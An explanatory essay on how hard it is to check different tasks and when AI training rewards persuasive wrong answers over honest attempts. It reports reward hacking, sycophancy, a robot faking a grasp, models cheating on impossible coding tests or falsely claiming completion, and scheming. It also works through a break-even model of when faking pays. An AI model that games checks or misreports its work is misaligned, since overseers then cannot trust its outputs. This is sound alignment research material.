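# How easily a task can be checked, and where AI systems first gain more from looking right than from being right

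## Approval as a training signal

A large language model's first and longest training teaches it to continue documents one fragment at a time, which alone makes it a poor assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name and then continues with scraps of web pages. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why developers add further stages, together called post-training. In these stages, the model writes answers and an evaluator, which may be a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model, judges them. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer the evaluator approved and less likely to give those it rejected.

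Approval is a better training signal the more closely it follows correctness. A computer can check a formal proof in moments, while an expert may spend weeks judging a research plan and still misjudge it. The checking difficulty of a task is the time, skill and money an evaluator needs to tell a correct output from a wrong one at a stated reliability. When the evaluator cannot or does not commit those resources, a wrong output can win approval by looking right. Approval gaming means producing output that wins approval without being correct, whether or not the system intends it.

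### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began with behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily specify, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Most choices took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the robot's controller. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robot did, which made the method affordable.

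OpenAI extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The model then produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer.

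From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, its reward r. Training sets the numbers so that the gap between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

In the last step, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. No contractor read these answers as they were produced. A penalty kept the language model close to its earlier behaviour, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything the contractors ranked.

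The approval signal was noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in their training data about 70% of the time. The contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, although OpenAI asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even so, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Approval and correctness can rise together, and it probably helped that the contractors could see the source text.

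### Two answers to one question

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, how a human rates it, and what reward it earns in training. Human ratings stand in for correctness because careful expert checking costs too much. A reward model stands in for human ratings because people cannot rate every answer in a training run. Training directly optimizes only the reward.

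In an invented example, a shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. One answer is just "$100", which is right because 80 is 80% of 100. The other works through friendly, well-ordered steps, taking 20% of $80 to get $16 and adding it back to reach $96, then closes with a reassuring check. If 60 of 100 hurried contractors nevertheless prefer the polished, wrong answer, a reward model that fits their choices must score it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

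Optimisation then magnifies the preference. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e^(d/β), where d is the gap in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If 60% of judges prefer the wrong answer and β = 0.1, the factor is about 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one about 58 times for every right one.

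The procedure worked as designed here. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in preference data is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. The contractors in the example may have rewarded clarity, effort or length, all of which are virtues in a correct answer.

### Verifiable rewards and rubrics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In its usual form, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a program compares each final answer with a reference or runs the submitted code against tests. Each answer earns 1 or 0, and training favours those that score above the group's average. With an answer key for the shirt question, "$100" would earn 1 and "$96" would earn 0, however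 well either was written.

The check covers only what someone built it to cover. If the answer key contains only the final number, a lucky guess with nonsensical working also scores 1. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that any evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

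Many requests have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. Another model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and each with a description and an air of mystery. Only one of its ten criteria mentions accuracy, and that criterion combines it with clarity and good organisation.

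The weights in a rubric can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose the shirt rubric has criteria for the correct price, an explanation and a check of the result. With equal weights, a lenient grader gives the polished wrong answer two thirds of the marks and the short right one a third. If the price has a weight of five and the other criteria one each, the right answer gets five sevenths and the wrong one two sevenths.

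Rubric grading is cheap. In a small training demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), which used about seven criteria per prompt, the grading model cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps. Lambert puts a relatively small contract for human preference data at around $500,000, though such a contract pays for far more than one demonstration.

The grader's weaknesses then enter the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grading model, and used three frontier models as a reference panel. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during the medical training run. A typical mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With the strong grader,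 the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But a better grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training, because answers had become more complete but less factually correct. The panel's rejection rates measure disagreement with stronger AI judges, which is close to error but not the same.

### Two ways for an evaluator to be wrong

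An evaluator can approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The following invented counts cover 200 answers from one model.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The evaluator marks 24 of the 80 wrong outputs as correct, so its wrong-answer acceptance rate, also called the false positive rate, is 30%. It rejects 12 of the 120 correct outputs, so its false negative rate is 10%.

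The choice of denominator matters, since the same 24 answers make up 18% of everything approved but 12% of everything judged. Mahmoud and colleagues report a false positive figure of 10.3% for their weak grader on medical questions. Their figures for agreement and both kinds of error add up to 100%, so each is a share of all judgements. The share of unmet criteria that the grader accepts must therefore be higher than 10.3%.

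Suppose the model trains further against this evaluator. It still gets 120 answers right, but its wrong answers have become more persuasive, and the evaluator approves 48 of them. Approval has risen from 66% to 78%, which looks like progress to anyone who tracks approval alone, but the acceptance rate for wrong answers has doubled to 60%. The training signal has also weakened, because the gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers has narrowed from 60 points (90% and 30%) to 30 (90% and 60%). Gupta and Joshi show that the signal shrinks in proportion to this gap when errors are random. If the gap reaches zero, the model can learn nothing from approval, and if it becomes negative, training favours wrong answers.

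Evaluators differ in the errors they make. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, which mostly meant losing useful signal. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number, because a model can learn to exploit consistent errors, such as a checker's preference for a certain word, tone or format, but not random ones. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a human answered at random, and models can tolerate higher error rates than that. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean rewards, though another model collapsed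 at 30%. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker.

### Error, habit and intent

A wrong answer can win approval for different reasons. The simplest is an honest mistake. The model gets the discount backwards, as many people do, and the evaluator misses it. This can happen even if earlier training never rewarded the model for being persuasive.

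A system trained on human approval can also learn a habit of looking good. In an early case from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The robot needed no concept of an audience to learn this, because training kept the movements that human viewers approved. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth. Such habits also reach products. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy.

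Deliberate deception also requires the system to register, in some sense, that an answer is wrong and to present it as right so that it will be accepted. The most worrying form is scheming, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Behaviour alone is often not enough to establish whether a false answer is deliberate deception. The paper cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This result is as consistent with a habit of reporting success as with an intention to mislead.

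The cause of the behaviour matters for detecting or curing it. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a hidden cue. It did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

Whether a task is exposed depends on the task and what its evaluator can check, not on which of these causes is at work. Honest mistakes, polished habits and planned lies all have to get past the same evaluator, and one that accepts no wrong answers stops them all. Where an evaluator does accept some wrong answers, habit and intent can raise the acceptance rate, and whether faking is worthwhile also depends on the system's chance of being right if it tries honestly. The white lines in OpenAI's robot scene worked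 without anyone first establishing what, if anything, the robot intended.

### Six classes of task

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which most people can do. A task is hard to supervise if it lacks clear criteria and human judgement of it is systematically wrong, not just uncertain. They argue that training on human feedback cannot be enough for such tasks, because approval does not indicate correctness.

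The kinds of work that people ask of AI systems spread widely over this range:

- Proofs and tested code: arguments that a proof checker can verify, or programs that run against a set of tests.
- Factual answers: short claims that a document, a database or a measurement can confirm or refute.
- Long essays: reports, summaries and arguments whose correctness depends on many claims and on the links between them.
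- Research proposals: plans for work that nobody has yet done, which reviewers judge on their promise.
- Forecasts: probabilities for future events. The criterion is clear, but the outcome may arrive months or years after the judgement, a situation called delayed resolution.
- Strategy advice: recommendations to a person, company or government about what to do, where nobody gets to see how the rejected option would have turned out.

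Real requests often mix these classes. A research proposal may contain facts about earlier work, a forecast of an experiment's result, and working code. An evaluator who runs only the code has checked only the part that is easiest to check.

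## What makes a task cheap or expensive to check

To check an output, evaluators need a criterion they agree on and, ideally, a quick and objective test for it. Checking is harder when it takes a long time to find out whether the output was right, when the author knows more than the evaluator, or when the work can't be split into parts that people can check separately. It is harder still when the author is looking for whatever passes the check.

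### A criterion and a test

Evaluators may lack a criterion because the request left something out, or because the right answer is a matter of taste. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates the two cases with a quantity called the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone has seen the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. In arithmetic, or code with a complete specification, the prompt removes all of it, so R* is 1 and Majumdar calls the task fully verifiable. Factual questions and medical diagnoses have an R* below 1 but could reach 1 with more information, such as a document or another test, so they are "ideally verifiable". Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable because some of the remaining uncertainty is subjective, and no further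 information removes it.

An answer can be clearly right or wrong and still take a lot of work to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking someone's answer takes about as much work as doing the addition.

Quick tests can often show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on an input nobody tried. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this with two small language models. For the smaller model, the public tests in CodeContests, a set of programming problems, caught 91% of wrong programs, but 21% of the programs that passed were still wrong. On another set, TACO, the tests caught nearly as many wrong programs (88%),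 yet 65% of those that passed were wrong. This is mostly because the model was much worse at TACO. The figures imply that about 6% of its programs there were right, against 25% on CodeContests, so the wrong programs that passed outnumbered the right ones. How far a pass can be trusted therefore depends on how often the model writes correct programs, as well as on the test.

Other checks were much weaker. A program that checked logic puzzle answers for basic rule violations caught 35% of the wrong ones. When the model looked for mistakes in solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, it caught about one wrong solution in eight.

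### Delay, skill and separate parts

Wei's example of something slow to test is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. An evaluator who has to decide sooner can only judge the reasoning, so their own knowledge matters more.

The same output can be easy for an expert to check and hard for anyone else, so the difficulty of checking depends on both the task and the evaluator. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using this gap in experiments where non-experts judge the work with various kinds of help and experts' verdicts are treated as the truth.

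Splitting work into parts can make it easier to check. A long essay can be broken into a list of claims, many of which someone with no special training can look up. Checking them all may still take more effort than writing the essay. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

The parts also have to be independent. Suppose ten studies support a conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people and AI systems can make serious errors of this kind when they combine evidence, even if each study is sound on its own.

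### Verifier's law

Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Engineers may need years to write the code behind Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. Checking an essay or a diet, however, is harder than coming up with one.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and thorough tests save people from reading a program line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers but not the obscure ones.

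Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The ease of training depends on five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: an evaluator can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely.
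- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The law rests on the idea that a neural network learns most when it can make many attempts and get informative feedback on each. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave similar conditions (quoted in Willison, 2025): the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for good ones. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving on them. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, where a computer can check and measure every proposal.

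The law helps explain why AI abilities are so uneven. Majumdar's comparison of benchmarks fits it. Where top scores on mathematics tests had levelled off, they were near 100%, while scores on most writing tests had levelled off well below the maximum. But Majumdar attributes the writing result to taste, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of taste from that of a lack of good checks.

Wei's law is about what developers can train a system to do, not whether the system will be honest about its work. Training rewards whatever the check measures. The arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" was fast and could handle any number of answers. It might have seemed accurate before training, if few answers contained the word. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems oversell their work, play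 down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measured rate, but it is consistent with training that rewarded apparent success on work the checks did not cover.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Many people believe it is, and computer scientists often base this intuition on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is, roughly, the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the conjecture is true, some problems in NP are easier to check than to solve, but NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth gives a counterexample from outside NP. Anyone can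 write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, replied in the comments that the belief comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Christiano compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is very hard to judge whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but the person asking can say "make it taller". Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can send back any program if it isn't obvious whether it will stop.

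Wentworth answered that the main difficulty was making a check work for every possible input, especially when an adversary chooses the input, rather than handling borderline cases. Peer review seems easy, he argued, only because reviewers do not have to catch everything. If missing a mistake carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under a similar rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

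Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good a check has to be. A one-in-three chance of detection might deter a contractor worried about their reputation, but it would be poor protection against a single catastrophic flaw. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that most of their wider disagreement about AI came from differing views on whether solutions are generally easy to check.

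### Sending unclear work back

An evaluator who can refuse unclear work can mostly avoid the difficulty in the halting example. The evaluator can accept only programs without loops or recursion, which are easy to recognise as programs that stop, or can require a proof that the program stops, as another commenter proposed. Likewise, it is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of two primes, but easy if the author supplies the primes. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalise a related belief about software in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, namely that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone else has supplied.

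Under this rule, the evaluator rejects correct work that is hard to follow and still accepts wrong work that looks clear. Suppose that, of every 100 attempts, 30 are right and clear, 2 are wrong but look clear, and the evaluator sends back the other 68. On average the evaluator accepts something after about three attempts, and 2 in every 32 accepted answers, or 6%, are wrong. Now suppose that training raises the number of wrong but clear-looking attempts from 2 to 20 and doesn't change the right ones. The average wait falls to two attempts, and the evaluator notices only that fewer drafts need to go back, although 40% of accepted answers are now wrong.

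### Errors selected to pass

Asking for another attempt after a rejection is riskiest when the system cannot do the task at all. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of bad outputs, and its errors are independent, a system that submits 50 bad outputs has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^50). Training has a similar effect because it reinforces whatever passed. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. After training on human feedback, the remaining errors will resemble those that people miss. An evaluator can therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers from a system trained against it than it did when tested on ordinary mistakes.

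Christiano thought that AI could help with hidden errors too. An attacker can put a flaw anywhere in a program, so the defender has to search everywhere, but confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone points to it. Christiano asked for examples of vulnerabilities that are hard to confirm even once pointed out, and had not found one among the entries to a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent. Wentworth objected that people would seldom notice such examples even if they were common, and cited unreliable juries as a sign that people cannot always follow a correct objection. Christiano answered that one can measure how many hours it takes to confirm a flaw, and can settle disputes about software by carrying out the attack.

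In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with over 20 billion installations, received the results of a scan of 178,000 lines of its code by Anthropic's Mythos model. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team worked on the list for "a number of hours" and kept one, a flaw of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. Checking the list took little time compared with searching the whole program, which supports Christiano, but it required people who knew curl well.

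The model did better on a much larger sample. Anthropic reported on 1,752 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. Developers had already audited curl's code unusually heavily, which may account for part of the difference.

Even when each claim is quick to check, checking them all can take a lot of work. The curl project received so much AI-generated junk that it stopped paying for security reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, the payments had ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg blamed the top prize for every report calling its flaw critical. The work continued after the payments ended. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg put the flow of reports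 at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15–16% describing confirmed vulnerabilities. By then, the reports were mostly of very high quality. In a later post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg described getting more than one long, detailed report a day and working longer hours than ever before.

None of this work can show that curl has no flaws left. Another commenter on Wentworth's post had raised this problem, arguing that an AI that points out one flaw after another gives no reason to trust it when it reports that everything is fine. While Stenberg was drafting the post about the Mythos scan, researchers sent in more suspected flaws. It takes far more work to check that a program has no flaws than to check that it has a particular one.

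### Crisp or fuzzy, easy or hard

How well people can judge a task does not depend only on whether it is crisp or fuzzy. Spotting a bus in a photograph, for example, is fuzzy but easy. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, and think this is why models have learned to write well from feedback.

Deciding what a body of evidence implies is fuzzy too, and all the experts can be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give it up.

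Crisp tasks can also take a lot of work to check. Whether a huge number is the product of two primes has a definite answer, but finding it may take an enormous amount of computing. More computing does help there, whereas on a hard-to-supervise task, where people tend to judge wrongly, more of the same effort can make the verdict less accurate. Suppose 101 reviewers judge a yes-or-no question independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. Only a different kind of evidence will help, such as the experiments that led physicists to abandon the aether. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about automated alignment research, where that evidence might come too late.

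### The six classes compared

The table scores each class of task from 1 (adds little to the effort of checking) to 3 (adds a lot), and lists the classes roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The scores are rough judgements of typical cases in which the evaluator has no special tools. They are not meant to be added up, because the lack of an agreed criterion can by itself make a task impossible to check.

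| Task class | No agreed criterion | No quick test | Late truth | Skill gap | Hard to split | Room to optimise against the check |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Proofs and tested code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Factual answers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Long essays | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Forecasts | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research proposals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Strategy advice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

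**Proofs and tested code** come first because a program checks them, so the result doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill. A proof checker covers every step, but tests cover only some inputs, and a system can learn to pass them without solving the problem. The 2 in the last column applies to the tests.

**Factual answers** have a clear criterion for correctness, but checking them requires finding and reading a source. A system can get good ratings for confident errors if its evaluators seldom do this.

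Long essays split into claims fairly easily, but a list of claims leaves out the argument that connects them and anything the author omitted. Readers also agree more about whether a date is wrong than about whether an account is balanced. Few readers will check everything, so good prose can easily hide bad reasoning.

**Forecasts** are easy to score once the event has happened. Until then, the evaluator can judge only the forecaster's reasons, which can be persuasive even when the forecast is bad. Forecasts get a 2 in the last column because a system can learn to please readers but has much less influence over a score that depends on the outcome.

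Reviewers of **research proposals** have to judge the promise of work that nobody has done, often in an area the author knows better than they do. They can check the cited facts and any preliminary code separately, but they can't settle the main question, whether the idea is worth pursuing, until someone has tried it, and sometimes not until long after.

Strategy advice gets the top score on every factor that makes a task hard to check. People often ask for it because they lack the expertise to judge it, and its parts depend on one another. What counts as success may depend on the client's values, and no one learns how the rejected option would have turned out.

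Individual tasks are often harder or easier to check than is typical of their class. A ten-line proof in ordinary prose can contain a gap that takes a specialist an afternoon to find, while almost anyone can check a date against its source in a minute. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked after a day, and checking advice on which of two loans to take may require only arithmetic.

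## When a persuasive wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt

Whether a system gains by faking an answer depends on how well the evaluator can check the answer, how likely an honest attempt is to succeed, and how much effort each approach takes. The simple model below combines these factors. Both the model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

A system can either attempt a task honestly or write an answer designed only to persuade. The comparison uses six quantities:

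- p: the chance that an honest attempt is right
- aR: the share of right answers that the evaluator approves
- aW: the share of honestly wrong answers that the evaluator approves
- aF: the share of faked answers that the evaluator approves
- kH and kF: the costs of an honest attempt and of a fake, in units of approval, so that a cost of 0.05 cancels out five percentage points of approval

An honest attempt is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns p·aR + (1 − p)·aW − kH. A fake earns aF − kF. Faking therefore pays when

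aF − kF > p·aR + (1 − p)·aW − kH

If the two costs are equal, they cancel. What remains on the right can be written as aW + p(aR − aW). As long as the evaluator approves right answers more often than honest mistakes, faking pays when p is below

p* = (aF − aW) / (aR − aW)

This is the break-even competence, the chance of being right at which an honest attempt and a fake receive equal approval. The system does not have to work any of this out, because training reinforces whatever receives more approval.

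### Two invented cases

The table applies the formula to a coding task with a good set of tests and to strategy advice judged by a client.

| | Tested code | Strategy advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers approved (aR) | 98% | 70% |
| Honest mistakes approved (aW) | 10% | 50% |
| Fakes approved (aF) | 30% | 65% |
| **Break-even competence (p\*)** | **23%** | **75%** |
| Chance that an honest attempt is right (p) | 80% | 40% |
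| Honest attempts approved | 80% | 58% |
| Share of approved honest answers that are wrong | 2.5% | 52% |

For code, an honest attempt earns more approval than faking if the system is right more than about 23% of the time (0.20/0.88). The system is right 80% of the time, so it does far better by trying. For advice, the threshold is 75% (0.15/0.20), so a system that is right 40% of the time does better by faking. If it switches to faking, approval rises from 58% to 65%, while the share of sound advice falls from 40% to zero.

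The advice is unreliable even if the system never fakes an answer. Of every 100 honest answers, the client approves 28 of the 40 right ones and 30 of the 60 wrong ones, so just over half of the approved advice is wrong. With code, the evaluator approves about 78 right programs and 2 wrong ones.

Small differences in effort matter much more when the evaluator is weak. If an honest attempt takes 0.05 more effort than a fake, the break-even success rate for code rises from 23% to 28%, but for advice it rises from 75% to 100%, so even a perfect adviser would gain nothing by doing the work instead of faking it.

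Researchers have studied a similar choice among people who face an automated decision. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) shows when a decision rule can lead people to improve and when it can only lead them to game the rule. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the overall pattern of behaviour depends on how gaming and improvement compare in effort and effectiveness. Moving the pass mark changes who games the rule, but not that pattern.

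### Hard tasks with good tests

Even on well-tested tasks, a system can get approved more often by faking than by trying if the tasks are too hard for it. In the code example, the tests catch nine out of ten honest mistakes, but a system with a 10% chance of success is approved only 19% of the time if it tries, compared with 30% if it fakes. A system can face such tasks even if its average success rate is high. One that gets 80% of programs right might have a 90% chance on seven tasks out of eight and a 10% chance on the other one, where it would gain by faking.

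Experiments broadly support the link between difficulty and cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five language models three puzzles, including the word game Wordle, at five levels of difficulty. They hid the solution in a file and left an exploitable bug in the game's code. For most models and puzzles, cheating became more common as the puzzle got harder. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 coding tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. It measured difficulty indirectly, from how much scores varied.

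But the incentive alone does not determine what a system will do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that were impossible because one test contradicted the rest of the task, so p was zero and a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of 120 runs, and models from Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 69% and 65%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 runs and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. In the break-even model, the Claude models behaved as if faking had a very large downside.

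A system's chance of success can also change while it works. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked a signal inside language models that corresponds to a task going badly. The signal rose before the models cheated, but no single threshold separated the models that cheated from those that did not. The rise is what we would expect if models are more inclined to cheat as success looks less likely, though the signal does not measure p directly.

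The rate at which honest mistakes pass, aW, may also differ between systems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the standard tests but failed much more thorough ones, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this link between lower accuracy and more false positives. If a weak system's honest mistakes pass 20% of the time instead of 10%, the break-even for code falls from 23% to 13%, so the incentive to fake is weaker, but only because more honest mistakes pass.

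### Evaluators who cannot tell right from wrong

Suppose a client approves 60% of honest advice, whether it is right or wrong, and 65% of fakes. An honest attempt then has a 60% chance of approval however competent the system is, so even a system that is always right would win approval more often by faking. The same is true whenever evaluators approve fakes more often than right answers, as the hurried contractors did when they preferred the polished $96 answer to the plain $100 one.

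In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested how the gap between aR and aW affects training. They trained a small language model to write Python programs and randomly reversed some of its rewards. As expected, accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. False approvals did more damage than false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, with the gap fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were approvals, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

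A positive gap doesn't guarantee that training will improve a system that can also fake. The client in the advice example approves right answers 20 percentage points more often than honest mistakes, so training on honest attempts alone should gradually improve the advice. But fakes earn more than honest attempts until the system is right 75% of the time, and training may turn it towards faking before it reaches that level.

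A sound proof checker removes the problem by setting both aF and aW to zero. If faking a proof and honestly attempting one take equal effort, the honest attempt is then the better choice whenever it has any chance of succeeding. If the attempt takes more effort than its likely reward justifies, the system may do best to give up, but the checker will still reject a fake. This protection covers only the formal statement that the checker receives, which may not express the intended problem.

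### Penalties for fakes

The basic model has no penalty for a system caught faking. Suppose the evaluator exposes a fake with probability d and then takes away F units of approval. Faking now pays only when

aF − kF − d·F > p·aR + (1 − p)·aW − kH

In the advice example, faking earns 0.07 more than an honest attempt (0.65 − 0.58). If the client exposes one fake in ten, any penalty above 0.7 makes faking a net loss on average. The economist George Stigler applied the same arithmetic to crime in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), building on Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*. In his example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100.

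Stigler also pointed out that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence. If the client mistakes one honest error in ten for a fake, honest attempts are sometimes punished too. At p = 0.4, 60% of honest attempts are wrong, so 6% of all honest attempts are punished, against 10% of fakes. The penalty must now exceed 0.07/0.04, or 1.75, for honest attempts to earn more than fakes. If the client mistakes right answers for fakes just as often, no penalty is large enough, because it falls equally on honest attempts and fakes.

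More serious offences should also carry larger penalties. Stigler observed that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Likewise, if an evaluator punishes a slight exaggeration as heavily as an invented result, a system that has already exaggerated has no further reason to avoid inventing results.

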